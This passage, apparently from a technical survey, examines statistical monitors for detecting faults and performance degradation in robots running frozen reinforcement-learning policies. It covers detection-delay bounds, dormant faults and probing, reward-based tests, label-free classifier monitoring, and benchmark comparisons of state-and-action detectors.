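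Even when the average delay is 31 episodes, some delays can be much longer. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, therefore study *latency*, a number of episodes that the delay reaches or exceeds only with a chosen small probability. For the half-deviation drop over 10,000 episodes, with a 5% chance of any false alarm and a 5% chance of a late detection, the main terms of their lower bound come to about 48 episodes. Their own detectors have a proven latency of about 290 episodes if the monitor knows both distributions. If it has to estimate both means, the proven latency is about 4,500 episodes, and the monitor also needs about 4,500 healthy episodes beforehand. The detectors may well be faster in practice, but for an unfamiliar fault the proven latency is still roughly 4,500 episodes.

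### When one episode can do the harm

Suppose the same fault also raises the chance of a fall that injures somebody from almost zero to 1% per trip. No monitor of this signal can detect the fault in fewer than 31 trips on average without more false alarms, and over 31 trips the chance of at least one such fall is about 27%. If the operator accepts a false alarm every 100 trips, or twice a day, the minimum average delay is still about 15 trips, over which the chance of an injury is 14%.

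The delay can also shrink if each episode supplies more information. *FAST* (2026) analyses monitors that choose which measurements to take, and its lower bound on the delay depends on the most informative choice available. A signal that falls by two standard deviations carries 16 times as much information as one that falls by half a standard deviation. Measurements at every step can even allow an alarm within the first bad episode, but the monitor still needs time to accumulate them, and some faults in Cao and colleagues' robot-arm experiment caused unsafe movements in under two seconds. Where a single episode can injure someone, the operator needs protection that doesn't wait for statistical evidence, such as limits on speed and force or a barrier between robots and people.

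### Changes that leave no trace

Suppose the parcel robot has a hip joint for stepping sideways. The corridor is straight, so the policy always commands zero torque from this joint. If the joint's motor loses 65% of its strength, it still delivers zero torque, and the robot walks exactly as before.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change *dormant*. A change is dormant under the current policy $\pi_0$ if

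$$\mathbb P^{\pi_0}_{\text{healthy},T}=\mathbb P^{\pi_0}_{\text{faulty},T}$$

for every time $T$ from the change until a new task arrives. Each side is the probability distribution of the whole trajectory, which means all the states and actions up to $T$.

The equality holds if the policy never reaches a combination of state and action at which the faulty robot would respond differently. A trajectory's probability is a product of one-step probabilities, and every factor is then the same for both robots. Any statistic calculated from the trajectory therefore has the same distribution with or without the fault, and $D$ in Lorden's formula is zero. A test that raises an alarm 5% of the time on the healthy robot will do so 5% of the time on the faulty one, however much data it uses.

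Exact equality is an idealisation. A real hip motor also has to hold the leg steady, so a weak one might let the leg wobble, and a temperature sensor could reveal a fault that the states and actions don't. But if a fault shifts the monitored signal by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, even the best monitor with one false alarm every 1,000 episodes needs about 430 episodes to raise an alarm.

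A degradation monitor correctly raises no alarm about the hip, because the expected return in the corridor hasn't changed. The hip causes harm when the operator sends the robot to a cluttered storeroom where it has to sidestep boxes. The monitor is also poorly suited to the storeroom, because its reference data come from the corridor.

### Probing before the next task

Nothing in the ordinary data can reveal a dormant change, so somebody has to make the robot do something else. Nguyen and Huynh propose a method called EG-MPT, which tests the joints before anyone knows what the next task will be:

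1. Send a short pulse to one joint and record how the robot moves.
2. Subtract the movement that a model predicts for a healthy robot, and measure how well the remainder matches the predicted effect of a fault in that joint.
3. Update the probability of a fault in each joint. Choose the next probe by how much it should reduce the risk for future tasks, relative to its cost.
4. If the response favours a fault, use its size to estimate how much strength the joint has left.
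5. After an alarm, make up to two further test movements to refine the estimate.
6. For each possible task, strengthen the commands to the weak joint and predict the return.

The last step ends with a decision to deploy or abstain. The method calculates a cautious lower limit on the return,

$$L=\hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted return. With $\alpha$ at 10%, this is three standard deviations below the mean. If $L$ reaches the return that the operator requires, the corrected policy runs, and otherwise a fallback does.

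In the main experiment, six simulated robots each used a single joint for their current behaviour. In 80% of trials, one of the unused joints dropped to 35% of its normal effectiveness. Each robot could make one eight-step probe every five rounds, and the new task arrived 15 to 35 rounds after the change. The table compares EG-MPT with probing joints at random.

| Simulated robot | Joints that could be faulty | Faults detected, random probes | Faults detected, EG-MPT |
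|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 16.5% |

Choosing probes well made a large difference, but detection fell steadily as the number of joints rose. Having enough time to probe mattered as much: in a separate test on four of the robots, EG-MPT detected 20% of faults when it had two chances to probe after the change and 69% when it had six. The humanoid's missed faults did little harm on average, because a new task needed the broken joint only one time in sixteen.

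The lower limits on return were less reliable than intended. Across four of the robots, deployed policies fell below their limit in 15.4% of cases, although the setting was meant to allow 10%. On two simulated walking tasks with fault severities absent from the calibration data, the rate was 26.7%, even though the method abstained 64% of the time. The limit is valid only if the model's predictions are well calibrated, which they evidently weren't here.

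EG-MPT also needs far more prior knowledge than a model-free monitor. The researchers trained 12 neural networks on 500,000 recorded transitions per robot and used 100 labelled calibration episodes. The method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed, that the fault scales its effect by a constant, and that the designer can list the possible future tasks. The second assumption failed for a simulated battery pack because its response saturated, and the method gave wrong severity estimates with high confidence. In a simulated power grid, the correction for a badly weakened generator could exceed what the generator could physically deliver.

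Probing is more disruptive and riskier on a live system than in these simulations, where each probe starts from a saved state that the simulator can restore exactly. A parcel robot would have to stop work, and a pulse through a weak hip might tip it over. Probing is also a mild form of the exploration that operators avoid by freezing the policy.

A charging dock with nobody nearby would be a sensible place for such a test. An operator could run the same test movement there every morning and compare the response with recordings from the healthy robot, without needing the learned model. If a fault shifted that response by three standard deviations, $D$ would be 4.5, and an alarm would take about two tests at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 mornings. The test would cover only the joints and loads it exercises, and a fault that appeared at noon would go unnoticed until the next day.

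### When the reward is late, missing or wrong

A monitor can also stay silent while performance really is falling, if the recorded rewards no longer reflect it.

Late rewards add directly to the detection delay. If a warehouse learns about damaged parcels from complaints that arrive three days later, a robot making 200 trips a day completes 600 more before the monitor receives the first relevant reward. The monitor then still needs data from enough bad trips to detect the change reliably.

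Missing rewards can hide the worst episodes. Suppose a normal trip earns 100 points, while a hard fall earns −100 and cuts the robot's radio link, so the trip never reaches the log. If the robot starts to fall hard on one trip in ten, its true average drops to 80 while the logged average stays at 100. The monitor could count every missing return as the lowest possible one, as long as it treats the reference data the same way, but a bad network connection would then cause false alarms. People could instead measure a random sample of trips, but if they check one in ten, collecting 31 measured trips takes about 310 trips.

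A single fault can also both worsen performance and make the recorded reward inaccurate. Many legged robots estimate distance from the movement of their joints. On a slippery floor the feet slide but the joints move almost as usual, so the recorded distance stays normal while the robot falls behind schedule. If slipping lowers the true return by 10 points and measurement error raises the recorded return by 10, the average recorded return doesn't change, and a test of that average can't detect the fault. If the whole distribution of recorded rewards stays the same, $D$ is zero, as it is for the unused hip, even though the robot is performing worse. More data or a better test of the same rewards can't reveal the problem, but a separate measurement can, such as trip times from scanners at both ends of the corridor.

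### Monitoring a classifier without correct answers

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can handle correct answers that arrive late, but it needs some of them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method intended to need none. D3M monitors classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In one test, the classifier predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so the correct answer for a survivor takes two weeks to arrive.

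D3M relies on the fact that many classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well. These classifiers mostly agree on familiar inputs. If they disagree on new inputs, at least one of them must be wrong, and it may be the deployed one.

The proofs concern an idealised version. It considers every classifier in a chosen family whose error rate on the training distribution is at most $\epsilon_f$, the error rate of the deployed classifier. For many batches of healthy inputs, it finds the alternative that disagrees most with the deployed classifier and records the disagreement rate. In use, it does the same with unlabelled new inputs and raises an alarm if the rate is above the top $\alpha$ of the recorded ones. Let $\epsilon_p$ be the largest disagreement rate on the healthy distribution and $\epsilon_q$ the largest on the new one. For two categories and independent inputs, Nguyen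 and colleagues prove three results:

- If no alternative disagrees more than before, the false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow.
- If $\epsilon_q>\epsilon_p$, the method detects the change with high probability, given enough training data and new inputs.
- If some alternative disagrees more than before but $\epsilon_q\le\epsilon_p$, the power stays close to the false-alarm probability, however many inputs arrive.

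The last case arises, for example, when one alternative's disagreement rises from 2% to 8% but another already disagreed on 10% of healthy inputs. The maximum hasn't risen, so the method misses the change. A more accurate classifier makes this less likely, because $\epsilon_p$ can't exceed $2\epsilon_f$.

These results concern disagreement rather than error. If the correct answer for each input stays the same and the family includes the correct rule, more errors always mean more disagreement, because the correct rule is one of the alternatives. More disagreement doesn't always mean more errors, because the deployed classifier may be right about the new inputs while the alternatives are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues state a condition under which it would, which requires disagreement to rise by at least twice an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. No actual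 shift can satisfy this condition, because the probability of any event, including disagreement between two classifiers, can change by at most the distance itself. The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers shifts that create no new disagreement, and a shift that is harmless for the deployed classifier can still trigger alarms.

The working version of D3M samples variations of the neural network's last layer instead of searching the whole family, so the theorems apply to it only loosely. On three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen, it detected the drop in 69%, 74% and 99% of batches of 50 inputs.

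#### What does not carry over to a policy

The most important obstacle is the assumption in D3M's proofs that the correct answer for each input stays the same. When the parcel robot's knee wears, the best torque in a given state changes, so the correct answer changes too. The same can happen to a classifier. If a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, their admission records can look the same as before while the predictions become wrong, and no monitor that reads only the inputs can detect this. Worn joints and slippery floors are changes that a robot's operator wants to detect. They often push the robot into unusual states, where disagreement might well rise, but D3M's proofs don't cover this case.

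Disagreement is also weaker evidence of error for policies than for classifiers. If two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question differently, one must be wrong, but two policies can pass an obstacle on different sides and earn the same return. Because an action affects later states, a small mistake may disappear at the next step or end in a fall, and counting disagreements in single states doesn't distinguish these outcomes.

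Consecutive states are also far from independent, so 1,000 steps of one trip provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate patients. An engineer could treat each episode as a single input, but would then need many episodes. D3M also requires a specially trained last layer inside the classifier, so it isn't a model-free monitor in the sense used here. Detectors that use states and actions without rewards can still work in simulation, but the support for them comes from experiments rather than these proofs.

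## Simulation experiments with monitors that read rewards

Greenberg and Mannor's early work from 2021 appears to be the fullest published test of monitors that read only rewards. They altered three simulated tasks while keeping the policies frozen, and in most cases their covariance-based tests detected the change far more often than standard tests did. But some of the largest differences came from changes that suited the new tests, and the simulator measured rewards more precisely than most robots could.

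### Three tasks and six tests

Greenberg and Mannor trained one policy per task with A2C and then froze it. The goal is to keep a rod pointing upwards in Pendulum, to run as fast as possible in HalfCheetah, and to make a simulated person walk without falling in Humanoid. After recording the reference episodes, they tested each altered version of a task in 100 separate runs. Every run started with healthy episodes, so the lookback windows were already full when the change came.

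| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes per run after the change | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookback horizons in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Checks per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| What changed | Control cost, action noise, length, mass | Control cost, mass, gravity | Control cost, leg size |

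The control cost is a reward penalty that grows with the square of the force used. BFAR set every threshold to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm per run. The standard tests were the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, and the new ones were the uniform, partial and mixed degradation tests.

### Which changes the tests caught

The new tests detected a raised control cost in every run of all three tasks, and noise added to the actions in every run of Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. With 100 detections in 100 runs, the true detection rate is very likely above 96%. The standard tests had very poor detection rates on these changes.

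The plain mean did worst in Pendulum, where it failed to detect the change at any control cost from 110% to 300% of the original. These increases had little effect on returns. The standard Pendulum task subtracts a control cost of 0.001 times the squared torque at each step, and the torque can't exceed 2. Tripling the control cost therefore lowers the return of a 200-step episode by at most 1.6 points, whereas a rod hanging straight down loses nearly 10 points in a single step. Returns vary by much more than 1.6 points depending on where the rod starts, so the plain mean had little chance of detecting the change. The new tests detected it because rewards hardly vary once the rod is upright, which makes even a very small added cost noticeable.

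An alarm for a loss of this size makes sense when a part is wearing out, because the loss may grow, but not when the change will never get worse.

A higher control cost also suits the new tests because it spreads the loss over the whole episode, which is close to the uniform drop that the theory assumes. It leaves a frozen policy's behaviour unchanged, however, so the action noise in Pendulum, which changes how the rod moves, is better evidence about machine faults.

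Some detections took longer. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL*, the slides for their conference talk, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) give the mixed test, the best all-round test, a 40% chance of having detected one change after 10,000 steps (ten episodes). The task must be HalfCheetah, because runs in the other two tasks end after 6,000 steps, and the change is probably a control cost 10% above normal.

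Two features of the comparison make it hard to say exactly how much better the new tests are. The published delays cover only runs that ended in a detection, so a test that detected faults in only the easiest few runs could look fast. CUSUM's allowance of 0.5 may also have been unsuitable. With that setting, the score still drifts downwards after a fault that lowers rewards by less than half a standard deviation per step, so an alarm depends on a run of unusually low rewards. With a smaller allowance, CUSUM might have detected more of the slight changes.

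### When more data made standard tests worse

In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests detected the change more often from the first 100 steps of an episode than from all 1,000, or even from ten whole episodes. Greenberg adds that the tests' detection rates sometimes hadn't fully recovered after many episodes. The noisiest rewards in HalfCheetah come late in the episode, presumably because small differences at the start grow as the cheetah runs. If a test doesn't reduce the weight of these late rewards enough, their noise hides the evidence from the less noisy early steps.

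The two-step task from the section on optimal tests shows how large the effect can be. Its first reward has variance 1 and its second has variance 100. If both fall by 1 point, a test with a 5% false-alarm probability has a power of 26% after only the first reward. A test on the plain mean has a power of just 7% by the end of the episode and 15% after ten episodes. The weighted test still has a power of 26% at the end of the first episode and reaches 94% after ten.

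For the parcel robot, this means a longer log doesn't necessarily make a simple average more reliable. If rewards vary much more at the end of each trip than at the start, perhaps because people crowd around the delivery point, the average over the first half might be the better signal.

### The longer pole

As the theory predicts, the uniform test failed on the longer pole in Pendulum, where the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly. The partial test also failed there, but it worked fairly well under stronger gravity in HalfCheetah.

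Only the mixed test gave at least reasonable results in every scenario, including the changes to the pendulum's length and mass. It gave reasonable results on the longer pole because it includes the plain mean, which counts every lost point equally. Despite its stricter thresholds, it never performed much worse than the best of its component tests.

These results make the uniform test hard to recommend on its own, even though it has the strongest proof.

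### What two lookback horizons add

In HalfCheetah, the tests raised alarms quickly with the five-episode horizon when the control cost rose by 30%. A 10% rise was too small to detect in five episodes and required the 50-episode horizon.

A long window averages out more noise than a short one, but just after a change it still contains mostly healthy episodes. Suppose a fault lowers an episode's score by a fixed amount, and scores are independent with equal variance. Five episodes after the fault begins, the short window contains only bad episodes, while nine-tenths of the long one is still healthy. The long window becomes more sensitive than the short one only after 16 bad episodes. Once all its episodes are bad, it can detect a drop about a third as large as the short one can ($1/\sqrt{10}$).

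Running both loses some statistical power, but is probably worthwhile for a robot that could either break suddenly or wear out slowly.

### Reference data and computing time

Greenberg and Mannor also measured power in the HalfCheetah tests where they found 300 reference episodes to be enough. Power was similar for every reference set size from 100 to 10,000 episodes in the two scenarios they tried, a 30% rise in control cost and a 10% cut in gravity. Even with 100 episodes, the first steps received the largest weights, although some later weights were still noisy.

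These were single tests at a 5% level, but a monitor that checks thousands of times needs a much stricter threshold. Suppose the healthy average over 300 reference episodes comes out one standard error too high by chance. The average of a 50-episode window from a healthy robot then looks 0.41 standard deviations too low, and a check that should reject once in 1,000 times rejects 3.7 times in 1,000. With 10,000 reference episodes, it rejects about 1.3 times in 1,000. An operator who uses a long horizon should therefore treat 300 reference episodes as a minimum. The parcel robot, at 200 trips a day, would collect 300 episodes in a day and a half and 10,000 in 50 days.

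Computing time is not an obstacle. Calibration took half an hour for each test. Running all six tests over thousands of episodes on one processor core took another ten minutes per scenario, or a fraction of a second per episode.

### Later comparisons

Few later studies test monitors that read only rewards, and there seems to be no independent replication of the 2021 results. The relevant experiments from 2026 use simpler reward monitors or different signals, and leave out the covariance-based tests. *The Informational Cost of Agency*, for instance, reports that a three-standard-deviation rule on rewards caught 44.0% of the perturbations in HalfCheetah, against 89.3% for its own measure. This is weak evidence of how a test that weights rewards by their covariance would perform.

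In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested a detector that reads only episode returns. The agents were still learning, so the experiment did not test a frozen policy. In the task, one agent sees the colour of a target and sends a message to the other, which has to move to the right landmark. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earns the reward.

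The experiments compared three versions of the detector. The simplest applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to the ten latest returns and a sample of slightly earlier ones. Another version first averages the returns over eight episodes. The full method, called PPR, also converts the averages into a running measure of how abruptly they change. The table gives averages over three training runs per scenario, with delays measured in episodes.

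| Signal tested | Delay, new reward rule | Delay, new colours | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 to 0.3 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 52 | 298 to 300 |
| PPR | 251 | 262 | 8 to 11 |

The smoothed version had the shortest delays, but it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before the change. A detector that missed the change and kept raising alarms at that rate could have had similar delays. PPR raised an early alarm only about once per 2,000 episodes, so its delays of about 250 probably reflect real detections. Some of the early alarms may reflect real changes, since the agents' behaviour kept improving.

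The threshold helps to explain both failures. At the chosen settings, crossing it requires nearly all of the recent values to lie above the earlier ones, or nearly all to lie below them. Raw returns are so noisy that this almost never happens. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes independent values, but neighbouring smoothed returns share seven of their eight episodes. They therefore rise and fall together, and the recent values can easily separate from the earlier ones by chance.

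PPR isn't a degradation test either, because its measure squares each change in the average, so an improvement can trigger it as easily as a decline. It also compares recent episodes with those just before them. If a knee wore down over several weeks, the average would hardly differ between one group of ten trips and the previous one, but a comparison with Greenberg and Mannor's fixed reference data would show the accumulated loss.

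*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with a frozen policy. CUSUM came last, with a mean AUROC of 0.495 over nine kinds of fault, no better than guessing. In this framework CUSUM can track rewards or other quantities, such as prediction errors, so the score doesn't establish how well reward monitoring works.

### How far the 2021 results carry over

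Greenberg and Mannor chose the changes themselves and used only one trained policy per task. The 100 runs capture chance variation between episodes, but not variation between policies. Another policy for HalfCheetah might have its noisiest rewards early in the episode, or similar noise throughout, and then the weights would help less.

All the changes in the experiments were abrupt. If wear instead lowered the average return by a hundredth of a standard deviation per episode, a check using a 50-episode window of plain returns and a threshold of one in 1,000 would have an even chance of raising an alarm only after nearly 70 episodes, which is longer than any run in the experiments.

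Gradual drift also requires careful calibration. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studies it in simulated locomotion, using a learned model's prediction errors instead of rewards. CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95% because the usual size of the errors changed over time, and the paper concludes that CUSUM is fundamentally unsuited to this signal. The 2021 experiments suggest that calibration can at least fix the false alarms. Rewards in those experiments also varied over the episode, but CUSUM's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% when its limit was set by simulation.

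Of all the features of these experiments, the simulator's exact rewards probably exaggerate the new tests' advantage the most. For two independent steps with variances of 1 and 100,000, like the most extreme pair in Pendulum, the plain mean needs about 25,000 times as many episodes as the weighted test to detect an equal drop. Adding independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 10 to both rewards cuts that factor to about 250, although the error is only about 3% of the higher-variance step's standard deviation. The weighted test is still far better, but its advantage would be much smaller on a real robot with no steps whose variance is as low as in Pendulum.

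The simulated episodes differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting state and any chance events, whereas the parcel robot's trips also differ in load, floor and traffic. A heavy parcel can lower every reward on a trip by a similar amount, just as a uniform fault would. Suppose a shared shift of this kind, with a variance of 1, were added to both rewards in the original two-step task, where the rewards' own variances are 1 and 100. The weighted test would then need twice as many episodes to detect the same drop. Measuring more steps per trip can't remove this limit, because a heavy load and a worn knee may look the same within a single trip. Recording each parcel's weight and comparing trips with similar loads would help more.

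## Simulation experiments with monitors that read states and actions

A heavy parcel and a worn knee joint can lower a robot's rewards by the same amount, but they probably affect its joint angles and motor commands differently. A monitor that reads states and actions can use these differences, react within a few steps, and work without reward measurements. In simulation, such monitors detect many kinds of change within a single episode, but few of the experiments check whether the change made the policy perform worse.

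### Four signals

Each monitor learns what healthy operation looks like from reference data, then gives each step a higher score the less it resembles that data. Most use one of four signals.

| Signal | What the score measures | Model-free |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the current state is from the reference states | Yes |
| Time-window features | How unusual the average, spread or rhythm of the last few steps is | Yes |
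| Prediction error | How far the next state is from a learned model's prediction | No |
| Model disagreement | How much the predictions of several learned models differ | No |

A common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$z_t=(x_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

where $x_t$ is the current state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference states. A deviation counts for more in a sensor reading that normally hardly varies. The formula suits reference states that form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. *Kernel density estimation* avoids this assumption by measuring how sparse the reference data are around the current state, but it works poorly when there are many readings.

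A worn knee may leave every single state looking ordinary and only change how one state follows another. To detect this, a monitor can train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. PEDM, a detector of this type that Haider and colleagues published in 2023, trains several neural networks, draws several predictions from each, and keeps the smallest error:

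$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\bigl\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is prediction $k$ of network $m$. Because of the minimum, a step counts as normal if any prediction is close, which helps when the same action can have several outcomes. A large error is still ambiguous, since the step may be abnormal or just hard to predict (*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

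Model disagreement works because models trained on different samples of the reference data tend to make similar predictions in familiar states and different predictions in unfamiliar ones. The score doesn't compare these predictions with the state that actually follows. If the knee wears but the robot stays in familiar states, the models can all make similar, wrong predictions.

None of the four signals requires rewards or access to the policy's internals. A monitor that uses a dynamics model, even one learned from recordings, isn't model-free, because its alarms depend on how well the model fits.

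### From prediction error to two statistics

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early benchmark from seven simulated tasks, each with a frozen policy. They recorded 10,000 healthy runs per task and 1,000 runs with each of eight faults. Each fault began at a random moment. Four faults affected the sensors, for instance by adding noise or setting a reading to zero. The other four changed the dynamics by altering wind, gravity or the robot's parts. They left out faults that made the policy fail almost at once, because a crash is easy to detect and the aim was to raise an alarm before one happened. Every fault lowered the average return, by 10% to 62% in the six tasks with positive returns.

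Their detectors predicted future observations and accumulated the errors with CUSUM. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, they used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal step above a random normal one. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC ranged across tasks from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics faults. The dynamics faults were harder to detect and usually reduced return more.

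The detectors raised false alarms on 9% to 18% of healthy steps, which Danesh and Fern consider too many for practical use. The average delays of five to seven steps are also less impressive at these rates, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 12% of steps would take about eight steps on average to raise one.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that monitors based on single-step prediction errors miss faults that persist over time. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes a series of similar errors instead of random ones. In their new tests, the policy had learned to cope with random noise. Partway through an episode, the noise became correlated, so that each value resembled an earlier one, but its magnitude stayed the same. When the noise affected the observations, PEDM's average AUROC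 was 0.59, not much better than guessing.

Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of features for each sensor reading over the last ten steps, such as averages, peaks and correlations over time. An *isolation forest* then scores the features. It repeatedly splits the reference data at random values and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits are needed to isolate it. DEXTER averages the scores over all readings. It ranked first in 17 of 18 tests with noise on the observations and 11 of 12 with noise on the states. On older tests with simpler faults, DEXTER generally did better than PEDM when the fault was minor and worse when it was severe.

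Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but replaced the hundreds of features with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier values in the window:

$$k=s\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\Bigr)$$

The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. The similarity is close to $s$ when a reading barely changes and close to zero when the latest value differs sharply from the others. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

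The next table gives averages of the AUROC values that Aljaafari and colleagues report. Pusher and Reacher are simulated robot arms. Their faults distort motor commands, change the arm's mass or apply a force to the arm.

| Tests | DEXTER | DEEDEE | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise (24 tests) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Pusher, minor faults (5) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Pusher, severe faults (5) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
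| Reacher, minor faults (5) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Reacher, severe faults (5) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

DEEDEE is a good choice for correlated noise, and its speed suits a small onboard computer. But the dynamics model performed much better on severe faults in Reacher.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither of its features measures correlation. The window average probably explains this. Independent errors largely cancel, so the average of ten has a standard deviation only 32% as large as that of a single error. With a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive errors, an illustrative value from Nasvytis and colleagues, the figure rises to 92%, so unusually high and low averages become far more common.

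Nasvytis and colleagues measured how much uncorrelated noise lowered the reward, but not how much reward the policy lost when the noise became correlated, so these noise tests don't show that the detectors found degradation.

### Comparing paths as strings

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, treat the sequence of states in an episode as a string of letters. The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the parcel robot normally passes through zones A, B, C and D but now goes A, B, B, D, the distance is 1. The method is model-free, but someone has to sort continuous readings into bins first.

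An agent with a fixed policy navigated a maze of 25 cells, moving in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipping sideways otherwise. Lee and Shim randomly altered these probabilities by four different amounts, generated 1,000 episodes for each, and measured each episode's edit distance from the best path. The average distance differed significantly from normal in all four cases. When the policy chose actions partly at random, the test failed to detect one of the four changes.

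In one case the average distance fell from 2.65 to 2.19, so the agent kept closer to the best path. The test still flagged this as drift because it detects differences in either direction.

Lee and Shim tried ten such measures and had no false alarms in the maze, but they tested each measure on only two comparisons between healthy sets of episodes. A measure with a 20% chance of a false alarm in each comparison would raise none 64% of the time. In a second experiment, they changed the gravity or pole length in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and trained a new policy for each setting. The paths may have differed because of the new policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about monitoring a frozen policy.

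### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors under the same conditions in OOD-RL-Bench. A frozen policy lands a simulated spacecraft and at each step fires the main engine, one of two side engines or none. The detectors learned from 30 healthy episodes. The researchers then introduced nine kinds of change, each in 20 episodes. Every change began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps to detect it.

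Earlier studies compared scores from before and after a change within the same episode. This can mislead because a spacecraft behaves differently near the ground than high above it, so a score may rise late in the episode without any fault. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge, separated later steps from earlier ones in healthy episodes with an AUROC of 0.812. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after a change with the same step of a healthy episode that had the same random seed. With this comparison, the divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

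*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar correction. In a pilot with one policy, detectors that took the action into account seemed to score 0.09 higher in AUROC than those that read only states. With matched steps and several policies, the difference was 0.010. The scores for DEXTER and DEEDEE come from comparisons within episodes, so they may be too high for the same reason.

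The next table gives averages over the nine changes. The last column is the share of healthy steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the steps after a change.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay in steps | Healthy steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (prediction error) | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-window features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
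| Model disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, and its score is the reconstruction error. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so PEDM's average delay of 272 steps means it often raised no alarm.

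No detector was best for every change:

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Time-window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-window features | 0.999 | 0 |
| All readings jump to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
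| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The researchers made the first five changes to the recorded observations after the episode had ended, so the policy never saw the altered readings and landed as usual. The near-perfect scores at the top of the table therefore measure how well the detectors recognise corrupted data in episodes where performance had not fallen.

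The change tied to the main engine was the hardest to detect, and PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes with this change. Its AUROC was low partly because the scoring counts every step after the onset as abnormal, even when the main engine is off. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps and the rest looked normal, even a perfect detector would score only 0.65. A similar fault in the parcel robot would be a knee that slips only when the robot brakes.

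Small changes were also hard to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every change of state was multiplied by 1.15, which is closer to early wear than the factor of 2.2 used in the main test of scaled movements.

These results come from one task and one policy. Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a definitive ranking, so engineers should repeat the comparison on their own robot.

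### Why a good ranking can come with late alarms

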